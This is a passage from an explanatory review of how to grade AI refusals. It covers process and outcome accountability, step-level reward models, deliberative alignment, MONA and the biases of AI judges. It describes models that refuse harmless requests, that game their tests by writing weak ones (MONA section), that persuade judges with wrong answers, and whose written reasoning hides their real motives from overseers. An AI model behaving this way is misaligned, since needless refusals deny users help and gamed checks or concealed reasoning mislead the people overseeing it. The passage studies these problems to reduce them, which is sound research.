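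But most of these experiments did not tell participants which methods the evaluator considered good, so people looked for a way of thinking they could defend to anyone, which made them more even-handed. Employees, in contrast, usually know which methods their boss approves of and can follow those methods even when they are poor. Patil and colleagues also note that participants under process accountability often expected an interview about their thinking, while those under outcome accountability were often just promised a bonus. The interview is more respectful treatment, which may explain part of the benefit of process accountability.

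A language model in training is probably more like the employee, because it learns from thousands of rewards what the judge approves of. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, tested the risk of conformity in people who had to make predictions from several unreliable clues. People held accountable for their process stuck too closely to the rules, while those held accountable for outcomes strayed too far from them. Which error is worse depends on how good the rules are.

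The benefit of process accountability also depends on the task. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that it improved judgments when people could weigh each clue separately and add up the results, but not in more complex tasks where the clues interact. Judging refusals is closer to the complex kind, since a request for a dose of medicine means something different after a message about suicide.

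Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, found no benefit even on the simpler kind of task. Participants learned to estimate how toxic invented insects were from features such as leg length. Some had to explain 20 of their 250 practice estimates well enough for another person to reproduce them. In later tests, they were about as accurate as people who had explained nothing, and they used the same strategies. Having to explain an estimate only made them less confident in it.

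The largest of these experiments lasted ten months. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) studied 1,850 people in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Participants estimated the probability of events such as a North Korean missile test. Everyone received the same training, which taught them, for example, to check how often similar events had happened before. The researchers then randomly assigned them to answer for their accuracy, their process, or both equally.

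Half of the process score came from other forecasters, who rated how useful each written explanation was and how well it applied the training. The other half measured habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The table shows the error of each group's average forecast, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2, and how often readers changed their own forecast after reading an explanation. On the error scale, a forecast of 75% for something that then happens scores 0.125.

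| What forecasters answered for | Forecast error | Readers who changed their forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Accuracy and process | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The process group wrote the most persuasive explanations and made the least accurate forecasts. Its explanations were still useful, because 85% of the changes readers made were improvements. But changes prompted by its explanations improved forecasts no more than changes prompted by other groups' explanations, so the extra persuasiveness wasn't a sign of better insight.

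The process group was slightly less accurate than the accuracy group (d = 0.23). The two groups did about equally well on early questions, but the process group fell behind on later ones. Chang and colleagues suggest that people held accountable for accuracy could learn from events that the guidelines had not covered.

In every group, people who reported using the trained methods more often were more accurate, yet the group with the strongest incentive to use them did worst. Rewarding a habit that good forecasters share does not necessarily make people better forecasters. Similarly, a model rewarded for reasoning that looks careful could fail to become more accurate.

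The tournament suited outcome accountability unusually well. It had more than 130 questions with definite answers, regular feedback, and a scoring rule that rewarded honest probabilities. A developer who wants to grade refusals has almost none of this, because the harm a refusal prevents or causes rarely appears in the log. The results therefore show that process accountability can hurt performance, but not that outcomes would be the better guide to refusals.

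### Grading the steps of a mathematical solution

Researchers first compared the two kinds of supervision on language models in mathematics. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) tested both on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Models trained only on final answers got about as many answers right as models trained with feedback on each step, and they needed less human labelling.

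Among solutions with a correct final answer, the best earlier method left reasoning errors in 14.0%. Uesato and colleagues reduced this to 3.4% by using feedback on reasoning steps or reward models that imitated such feedback. They also reduced the share of wrong final answers from 16.8% to 12.7%. Checking only final answers would have missed the larger improvement.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used harder competition problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. People labelled about 800,000 solution steps as correct, incorrect or neutral, and the researchers trained a reward model on these labels. The model estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. A solution with ten steps, each 95% likely to be correct, would score about 0.60.

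For each of 500 test problems, the reward model then chose the solution it rated highest from up to 1,860. Its choice was correct 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models had different training data, but feedback on steps also did better in a smaller, better controlled comparison.

Developers have still relied heavily on final answers since then. DeepSeek trained its R1 model (2025) mainly with automatic checks of whether answers were correct. It also tried rewarding individual steps but gave up because steps were hard to define and hard to check, and the model could easily exploit the reward model. Checking steps remains essential for proofs, which have no short final answer to compare with an answer key. If a model writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check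 every step without an AI judge.

### Why a refusal is harder to grade than a proof

One invalid step is enough to break a proof, so it makes sense to score a proof by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. A decision to refuse, however, rests on estimates and on a judgment about how much each consideration should count. A model might give three good reasons and one poor one for refusing, and the refusal could still be sound. It might also write only true sentences but fail to consider that a parent could be asking.

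Even a careful judge may not be able to settle a disputed step. Suppose that answering the household-chemicals question gains 1 point for each honest user and loses 300 points for each user who means harm. If 2 in 1,000 users mean harm, answering gains 998 points and loses 600, so the model should answer. If 5 in 1,000 mean harm, answering gains 995 points and loses 1,500, so the model should refuse. A judge without data on users might accept either estimate as reasonable, and would then have to approve two lines of reasoning that lead to opposite decisions.

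Hindsight bias can also affect how a judge grades such a step. If the judge knows that this user hurt someone, an estimate of 5 in 1,000 may seem more realistic than 2 in 1,000. Grading the reasoning therefore protects against outcome bias only if the judge does it before learning what happened.

The way someone describes a situation can also affect how much weight a consideration gets. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 language models moral dilemmas and changed the descriptions to stress the benefits of breaking a rule, the suffering of a victim, or a family tie. Most models became more likely to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points, and letting them reason first made little difference. People's choices shifted too. The models were choosing actions rather than grading reasoning, but the experiment suggests that a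 judge's view of whether a refusal gave enough weight to a user's distress could depend on how vividly the user described it.

### Deliberative alignment

Deliberative alignment is OpenAI's method for teaching a model to reason about a written safety policy before it answers. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Deliberative Alignment*. It has five steps:

1. The developers start with a model that can reason at length and has learned to be helpful, but has had no safety training.
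2. They show the model a user's request together with the relevant part of the policy. The model writes out its reasoning, which refers to the policy, and then a response.
3. A judge model that also has the policy scores these examples, and the developers keep the good ones. At this stage, the judge can read the reasoning.
4. The developers remove the policy from the prompts and train the model to reproduce the reasoning and the response. The model thus learns to recall the policy without seeing it.
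5. In the reinforcement stage, the model writes new responses and a judge with the policy rewards them. The developers hide the reasoning from the judge at this stage.

The method therefore combines both kinds of supervision. The third and fourth steps teach the model what good reasoning looks like, while the fifth rewards only the final response. Guan and colleagues hid the reasoning in the fifth step because rewarding it directly might teach the model to write deceptive reasoning.

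OpenAI found that models trained in this way were better than its earlier models at resisting attempts to trick them into harmful answers, and refused fewer harmless requests. A bias towards caution alone would have increased needless refusals, so the result is encouraging. But the method changes several things at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from judging the reasoning.

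The quality of the reasoning also depends on the policy. A written policy gives the judge a standard that doesn't depend on what happened to the user, which should leave less room for outcome bias. But it may also encourage the conformity that Patil, Tetlock and Mellers found in people. A model could learn to justify a refusal by citing the right paragraph of the policy in a case its writers never considered.

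### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") at Google DeepMind for multi-step tasks. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each step is credited with the rewards that come after it. A model can therefore learn to take an early step only to make a later reward easier to get, even if no human would understand or approve of that step.

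One of their experiments has two steps. The model first writes tests for a programming task and then writes code that has to pass them. With ordinary training, it learns to write weak tests, because weak tests make the second step easy. MONA changes how the first step earns its reward:

1. The model proposes a step, here a set of tests.
2. An overseer, who can be a person or an AI model, considers how useful the step is likely to be later and gives it a score.
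3. The training algorithm rewards the step with this score and ignores everything that happens afterward.
4. The model moves on to the next step, which earns its own reward.

In an invented example, a model writes tests in the first step, and an overseer scores weak tests 0.2 and strict ones 0.9. In the second step, code that passes the tests earns 1 point. The code always passes weak tests but passes strict ones only a fifth of the time, so strict tests earn an average of 0.2 points in that step. Ordinary training adds the rewards from both steps, so the model learns to write weak tests, which total 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 points against 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 for strict ones. Under MONA, only the overseer's scores of 0.2 and 0.9 count towards the choice of tests, so the model learns to write strict ones.

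The third step would keep one source of outcome bias out of training, although Farquhar and colleagues did not study refusals. If a user reports an injury after the model answers a question, that report can't lower the answer's reward. The overseer's forecast can still be wrong, and an overseer who vividly imagines an injury may score a sound answer too low. MONA also can't prevent a trick that the model completes within a single step. A developer who ignores later results can't learn from them, which may be why the process group in the forecasting tournament fell behind.

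### Can AI judges recognise bad reasoning?

All of these methods need a judge that notices when reasoning is bad. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the CALM benchmark, which includes a test for fallacy oversight, the error of overlooking flawed steps because the final answer is right. The six judges tested avoided this error in 91.7% to 98.5% of cases. However, when the researchers asked two models to name the bias that a judging prompt might trigger, GPT-4 Turbo identified fallacy oversight in only 52% of cases and Claude 3.5 in 46%. Both almost always recognised an appeal to majority opinion.

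Lukassen and colleagues repeated the fallacy test in October 2026 with 500 maths and science questions. They counted how often a judge stayed with an answer after its reasoning had become nonsense, then subtracted how often the judge changed its verdict when shown the same prompt twice. GPT-6.1 Sol stayed with the flawed answer in about 8 of 100 cases and changed about 1 in 100 verdicts on a repeat, leaving 7 overlooked flaws per 100.

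| Judge | Overlooked flaws per 100, beyond chance |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35 |
| GPT-4o | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse than in the original test, where it scored 91.7%. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Lukassen and colleagues varied the order of the answers, while the original data always showed the better answer first. The 2026 judges were far better than GPT-3.5 Turbo but no better than GPT-4o.

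These low rates are weak evidence of how judges handle subtle mistakes, because the flaws were absurd. In one item, a magazine costs half as much as a $4 book, and a pen costs $1 less than the magazine. The flawed solution divides by the number of unicorn horns in a fairy tale and still concludes that the pen costs $1. A judge can easily tell this from a sensible solution. A refusal that overestimates the share of malicious users by a factor of three has a less obvious flaw.

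Judges don't seem to need to write out an explanation to catch such obvious flaws. The researchers also tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text. Two of them, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are built on Qwen3.8-27B and overlooked 4 and 3 flaws per 100, about the same as Qwen3.8-27B itself, which explained its verdicts.

The same judges were much more sensitive to style. When a language model rewrote one of the answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the five judges from 2026 changed 29 to 38 verdicts per 100 beyond what chance would explain. Tone may not account for all of this, because the rewriting may also have made some answers less clear. A judge that reads a model's reasoning as well as its response has more text to react to, and surface-form bias could affect its verdicts on both the reasoning and the response.

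Experts can list in advance what a good moral argument should contain, even when there is no set of correct answers to check it against. *MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2025) is a benchmark that does this for 1,000 moral scenarios, with more than 23,000 criteria. The criteria cover, for example, whether a response identifies the important considerations, weighs them against each other and gives usable advice. Models' scores on maths, coding and science benchmarks did not predict their scores on MoReBench. A judge that is good at checking proofs may therefore be poor at assessing the reasons for a refusal, although MoReBench tests how models reason, not how they judge.

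A list of criteria makes judging easier because the judge can check one point at a time. It also shows a model what to mention. If one criterion is whether the response considers innocent users, a model can earn the point with a sentence about them and still refuse for the same poor reason as before.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests judgment without such a list. AI judges chose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would get between 37 and 55 pairs right about 95% of the time, so even the best model, which got about 55, was barely distinguishable from chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

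Research proposals differ from refusals, and a model may be better at applying a safety policy than at recognizing promising research. But in both tasks the judge must assess a plan on its merits, without a result to check it against. Models that do well on questions with correct answers can evidently do badly on tasks without them, and even the experts' labels are opinions that other people only sometimes share.

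### When the written reasoning is not the real reason

The main objection to judging reasoning is that the reasoning a model writes before its answer may not have produced the answer. Researchers call written reasoning faithful when it reflects the process that produced the answer. A model might settle on a refusal as soon as it reads the word "gas" and then write a balanced paragraph about who might be asking. A judge would give the paragraph a high grade, even though the model would have refused without it.

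AI judges give explanations that leave out what influenced them. In case studies by Ye and colleagues, a judge consistently gave higher scores to answers presented as revisions, but its explanations never mentioned the revision. An explanation can also deny an influence. In one case, a prompt said that 90% of people preferred the worse of two answers, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the better one, writing that popularity is no measure of accuracy. Yet across the whole test, such claims changed about 6 more of its verdicts per 100 than would be expected by chance.

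Rewarding the reasoning can make this problem worse. Suppose a judge takes points off whenever a model writes that it is refusing because of an alarming word. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer reacting to the word, or by no longer mentioning it. Both changes earn the same reward, and leaving out a sentence may be easier to learn than changing how the model makes decisions. If the model learns to leave the sentence out, the developer will see reasoning that looks better and the same needless refusals, without the sentence that revealed their cause.

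One reply is that developers can reward only the final response, as in the reinforcement stage of deliberative alignment, and still read the reasoning to find out why a model refuses. The model then has no direct incentive to hide its reasons. If a single word often appears in the reasoning as the cause, developers can add harmless prompts with that word to the training data and reward good answers to them. They can also edit the reasoning and check whether the response changes, which helps to show whether the model relies on it.

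This works only as long as the reasoning stays informative when it isn't rewarded, and nothing guarantees that. In deliberative alignment, the model has already learned to imitate reasoning that a judge approved. Developers also choose which models to keep, so if they retrain a model until its reasoning looks good, they select for good-looking reasoning without ever rewarding it.

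## How can a judge be tested for outcome bias, and what reduces it?

Researchers can test a judge for outcome bias by giving it the same response several times and changing only what it is told about the result. The most reliable way to reduce the bias is to remove the result from the judge's input, because language models are poor at ignoring what they have read. Removing the result doesn't reduce surface-form bias, since the judge can still see that a response is a refusal. Writing the criteria in advance or asking the judge for its own answer first can reduce surface-form bias, but both can introduce new errors.

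### A test with 18 versions of each request

The following test, apparently still untried on refusals, combines features of published experiments:

1. Choose requests for which refusing and answering are about equally defensible. In the earlier example, where answering gains 1 point for each honest user and loses 300 for each malicious one, the two choices break even when about 3.3 in 1,000 users mean harm.
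2. For each request, write a refusal, a hedged answer and a confident answer. Pair each with sound reasoning, which considers who might be asking, and with unsound reasoning, which reacts to a single word. The wording of the response stays the same.
3. Ask experts who know of no outcome to rate the six combinations. Keep only the requests for which the three responses with sound reasoning get about the same rating, and the three with unsound reasoning do too.
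4. Show the judge the reasoning, the response and everything the model saw, including the share of users who mean harm, and say that nothing is missing. Otherwise, a lower rating after an injury could be a fair inference.
5. Assign one of three versions at random: a note that someone was injured after the response, a note that nobody was, or no note. Use the same injury for all six combinations.
6. Collect each rating in a new session, since people and some models rate more evenly when they see both outcomes together. Then ask how likely harm had seemed beforehand. If the rating falls after an injury but this estimate doesn't rise, the judge has outcome bias without hindsight bias.

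Baron and Hershey tested for outcome bias by keeping a decision fixed and varying its result. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) applies a similar method to AI judges by attaching invented labels to responses, such as a claim that an expert wrote them. The response has to stay fixed because outside information can change an answer as well as its rating. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) measures these two effects separately in systems where models see each other's answers.

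Researchers should compare the judge's ratings rather than rely on its explanations. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad and Rohban (2025) labelled responses by age (old or new) and by source (expert, other human, language model or unknown). GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured responses labelled as new or as an expert's work, but their explanations almost never mentioned the labels.

### How to tell the two biases apart

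The table shows invented average ratings from such a test, on a 10-point scale.

| Response | Reasoning | Note: injury | No note | Note: no injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Sound | 7.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Hedged answer | Sound | 4.0 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Confident answer | Sound | 5.0 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Refusal | Unsound | 5.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Hedged answer | Unsound | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Confident answer | Unsound | 3.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 |

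Outcome bias is the rating with the "no injury" note minus the rating of the same response with the "injury" note. It is 1 point for refusals and 2.5 points for both confident and hedged answers, or 2 points on average. Form bias is the difference in ratings between equally sound responses without a note. Compared with a confident answer, this judge rates a refusal 1 point higher and a hedged answer 1 point lower, although the experts rated all three about the same.

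Without the middle column, researchers could easily misjudge the form bias. With only cases that ended in an injury, they would see the refusal lead the confident answer by 2 points, but half of that lead comes from the judge penalizing an injury more heavily after an answer than after a refusal. With only harmless cases, they would see a lead of half a point. A judge with only form bias would give each response the same rating in all three columns, while a judge with only outcome bias would rate all three sound responses equally when there is no note.

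The unsound rows show how much the judge rewards good reasoning. Sound reasoning adds 2 points, while a good outcome adds 2.5 to the score of an answer. An unsound confident answer that hurt nobody therefore scores 5.5, while a sound one that preceded an injury scores 5.0. A judge that gave every response a 7 would show neither bias but would be useless, so a good remedy has to reduce both biases without reducing the 2 points for sound reasoning.

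Averages can also hide biases that point in opposite directions. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) found that GPT-4.1 usually favoured the user's side in a dispute but sometimes the other side. They argue that such errors don't cancel out, because each one can harm somebody. Researchers should therefore also report the average size of the differences, regardless of direction, and repeat some identical prompts to see how much of that average is due to chance.

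### Removing the outcome

Telling a judge to ignore the outcome may not work. Christian and Mazor tested instructions to ignore race and gender, using GPT-4.1 and the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B. They wrote 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Some versions mentioned the person's race and gender, and a blind version did not. The table shows the average distance between the models' verdicts and their own blind verdicts.

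| What the model received | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, with no instruction | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| An instruction to ignore them | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| An instruction to decide as if it did not know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| A redacted copy as well, and an instruction to consider only that | 7.25 | 3.81 |

The unit is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of a "yes". A shift of 3.85 logits raises the probability of a "yes" from 50% to 98%, though it may not change a verdict that was already almost certain. The instructions partly reduced the models' systematic preferences for particular groups, but they moved individual verdicts further from what the models would have decided without the information.

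Removing the information from the prompt worked much better. Christian and Mazor let each model send a redacted prompt to a fresh copy of itself and read the copy's verdict. When the researchers did the redacting, both models mostly adopted that verdict, and no significant preference for any group remained. When GPT-4.1 was told to ignore race and gender and could choose whether to consult the copy, it did so in only 24% of cases, and a third of its redacted prompts still contained gendered pronouns. It also sometimes overruled the copy. In disputes between the user and someone else, it followed the copy's verdict 83% of the time when that verdict favoured the user and 76% of the time when it didn't.

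A developer can avoid these failures by using ordinary code to cut the transcript right after the response, then treating the judge's verdict on the cut transcript as final. This requires no extra model calls, whereas self-blinding requires at least one. The developer should also remove reviewers' opinions, because false expert notes misled the judges in *Grounded but Not Immune*.

In the worked example, removing the notes would leave only the middle column. The outcome bias would be gone, but the refusal would still get 8 points and the hedged answer 6, and the judge could still imagine an injury that the refusal prevented.

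Forensic scientists have a similar problem when the biasing information is part of the evidence. *Biased and Biasing*, a review of bias in the legal system, gives the example of an autopsy, which shows the pathologist the race of the deceased. But a pathologist can assess X-rays of the injuries without knowing the person's race. Similarly, one AI judge could assess a model's estimate of who might be asking without seeing whether the model went on to refuse. This would hide the form of the response for part of the evaluation, provided the model's reasoning doesn't reveal it.

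### Revealing the outcome last

Sometimes a reviewer needs to know the outcome, for example to check whether the log omitted a warning that the model received. Forensic examiners likewise have to compare crime-scene evidence with a suspect's sample, although seeing the sample can change how they interpret the evidence. *Sequential Unmasking*, a 2008 letter about DNA analysis, proposed that they examine and document the crime-scene evidence before seeing the sample.

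*Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and Meissner, 2015) proposes two additions and calls the resulting method linear sequential unmasking. Examiners should also record how confident they are in their judgments, and laboratories should limit later changes. For example, an examiner who wants to revise a confident judgment might need a blind review by a colleague. Examiners still receive relevant information, but only after they have committed to an interpretation.

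Experts can change their interpretations when they learn about a case. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments of the same prints after hearing that a suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

*Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* (Dror, Wolf and colleagues, 2022) suggests that putting the evidence first may not be enough. The 252 participants, recruited through a professional organization for medical examiners, classified four gunshot deaths. Everyone saw the same autopsy photographs and, either before or after them, a randomly assigned background story that suggested suicide or homicide. In one group, after seeing the photographs of the first death, 2 people chose suicide and 22 chose homicide. After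 the suicide story, 28 chose suicide and 3 chose homicide.

Some of these changes were reasonable. Photographs of a single gunshot wound may show little about who fired, and investigators often need background information to classify a death. An AI judge that already has the full record doesn't have this reason to change its rating when it learns of an injury.

An experiment on language models had better results, perhaps because it included a rule about when to change a judgment. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) draws on Baron and Hershey's work and treats a user's complaint as the outcome. Before reading the complaint, an AI agent lists the main claims in its work, the evidence for each and its confidence in each. Under the rule, it must then keep well-supported claims unless a specific objection turns out to be right.

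Bui tested five Gemini models on reports and calculations. In 75 trials where the work was good and the complaint was mistaken, the agents spoiled the work 54.7% of the time without the method and 12.0% with it. When they wrote the same list after reading the complaint, the rate was 45.3%. The method made little difference when the complaint was valid. The agents fixed 23 of 25 flawed pieces of work with it and 24 without it.

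In a separate test on code, neither the list nor the rule worked without the other. Bui's agents were defending their own work, so the results may not apply to judges. However, locked notes also made judges' comparisons of summaries more stable. The method requires one extra model call per turn.

An AI judge could follow the same procedure by rating the response and recording its confidence before it sees the outcome. It could then change the rating only if the outcome revealed something about what the model had known. This would not reduce form bias, because the first rating would already contain it.

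Developers would also have to decide whether the judge reads the model's reasoning or its response first. Experts can disagree about the order in which to review evidence. Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, asked 52 legal psychologists how they would review a child's statement to the police. Nineteen would read the transcript, watch the recording and then read the suspect's statement, while 16 would watch the recording before reading the transcript. Some considered the recording the most accurate evidence, and others worried that the child's visible emotions would bias them.

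### Writing the criteria first

Criteria written in advance leave a judge less room to reward a refusal for looking safe. The people who write the criteria must not know the outcome either. If they have just read about an injury from one rare mixture of cleaners, they may think an answer obviously has to warn about that mixture.

The best-known medical example is HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which an AI judge checks responses to health questions against criteria from physicians. Researchers measure the judge's agreement with physicians on a scale where 1 is perfect. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports 0.707 for GPT-4.1. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.698 for the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B and 0.672 for agreement among physicians.

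AI judges with fixed criteria can therefore agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. That is a modest standard, because *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of all cases and 19.2% of those about hedging. These comparisons also don't measure outcome bias.

Baek, Hur and Kim (2026), in *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*, tested the effect of the criteria themselves by having four open-weight models score the same diabetes recommendations with and without patient-specific criteria. Some recommendations came from models that had received reference documents, which should have made the recommendations better. Without criteria, average scores for all seven evaluation questions were between 74 and 78 out of 100. With criteria, they ranged from 27 to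 66, and the gap between the better and worse recommendations was 1.76 to 5.10 times as large. Part of this may come from the scoring method, because the judges rated each element separately when they had criteria but otherwise gave a single overall score.

If criteria had a similar effect on judgments of reasoning, they could make outcome bias less damaging without reducing it. Suppose they raised the value of sound reasoning in the worked example from 2 points to 4, while the outcome bias for answers stayed at 2.5. A sound answer followed by an injury would then score higher than an unsound answer followed by no injury.

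The main drawback is how much of the experts' time this takes. To save that time, the judge can read only the user's request and write four to seven checkable questions before it sees any response. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) uses this method as a baseline and aims to close the gap in quality between such criteria and human-written ones.

Criteria can also introduce errors of their own:

- **Order.** *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that merely reordering the scoring options changed which response came first for 15% to 41% of prompts.
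- **Wording.** *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that small changes in wording alter the verdicts of safety judges. It also warns that detailed criteria can make judgments of code worse if some of them are irrelevant.
- **Predictable verdicts.** *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that the text of the criteria alone helps to predict a judge's verdicts, including on HealthBench. This may be because some criteria are easier to meet, but it could also mean that judges partly react to the criterion instead of the response.

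A criterion meant to prevent outcome bias can contain it. For example, "The response does not help a malicious user" favours every refusal if used alone. A judge that is told about an injury may still apply a criterion more strictly, so developers should also remove the outcome from the judge's input.

### Committing to an answer first

A judge can also answer a request itself before it reads the response it has to grade, which gives it something to compare the response with when there is no answer key. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 11 judges, mostly on questions with definite answers. In ordinary judging, the share of answers these models accepted was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that was correct.

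When judges used their own answers as the reference, the correlation between answering a question correctly and judging a response to it correctly rose by 0.35 on average. On MMLU Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the method beat ordinary judging only when the judge answered more than about half the questions correctly. A judge whose own answer is wrong can reject a correct response because the two don't match.

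In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a model had learned to write wrong answers that persuaded a judge. When the judge committed to its own answer first, it accepted only about 1% of wrong answers in a check of 128 questions, although it could still see those answers.

In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), committing first completely solved the problem on a programming task where the judge's own solution was correct. On another task, the judge's solution passed only two-thirds of the hidden checks, and in one of two runs, the programs it was helping to select ended up passing exactly the same share.

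A refusal has no hidden checks to reveal such an error. If the judge would refuse to tell a teacher which household chemicals are dangerous together, committing first might make it mark down sound answers more consistently. Judges already tend to favour their own responses. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own, and on average each placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did.

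Asking the judge for a range of acceptable responses might reduce this problem, because a borderline request can have more than one sound response. For the chemicals question, the judge could commit to accepting either a hedged or a confident list of combinations, and state what in the conversation would justify a refusal. Developers could compare a sample of these commitments with experts' views before relying on the judge. The judge writes one extra answer per request and can reuse it to evaluate every response to that request. It has to write this answer before it sees the outcome, which could otherwise bias the answer too.
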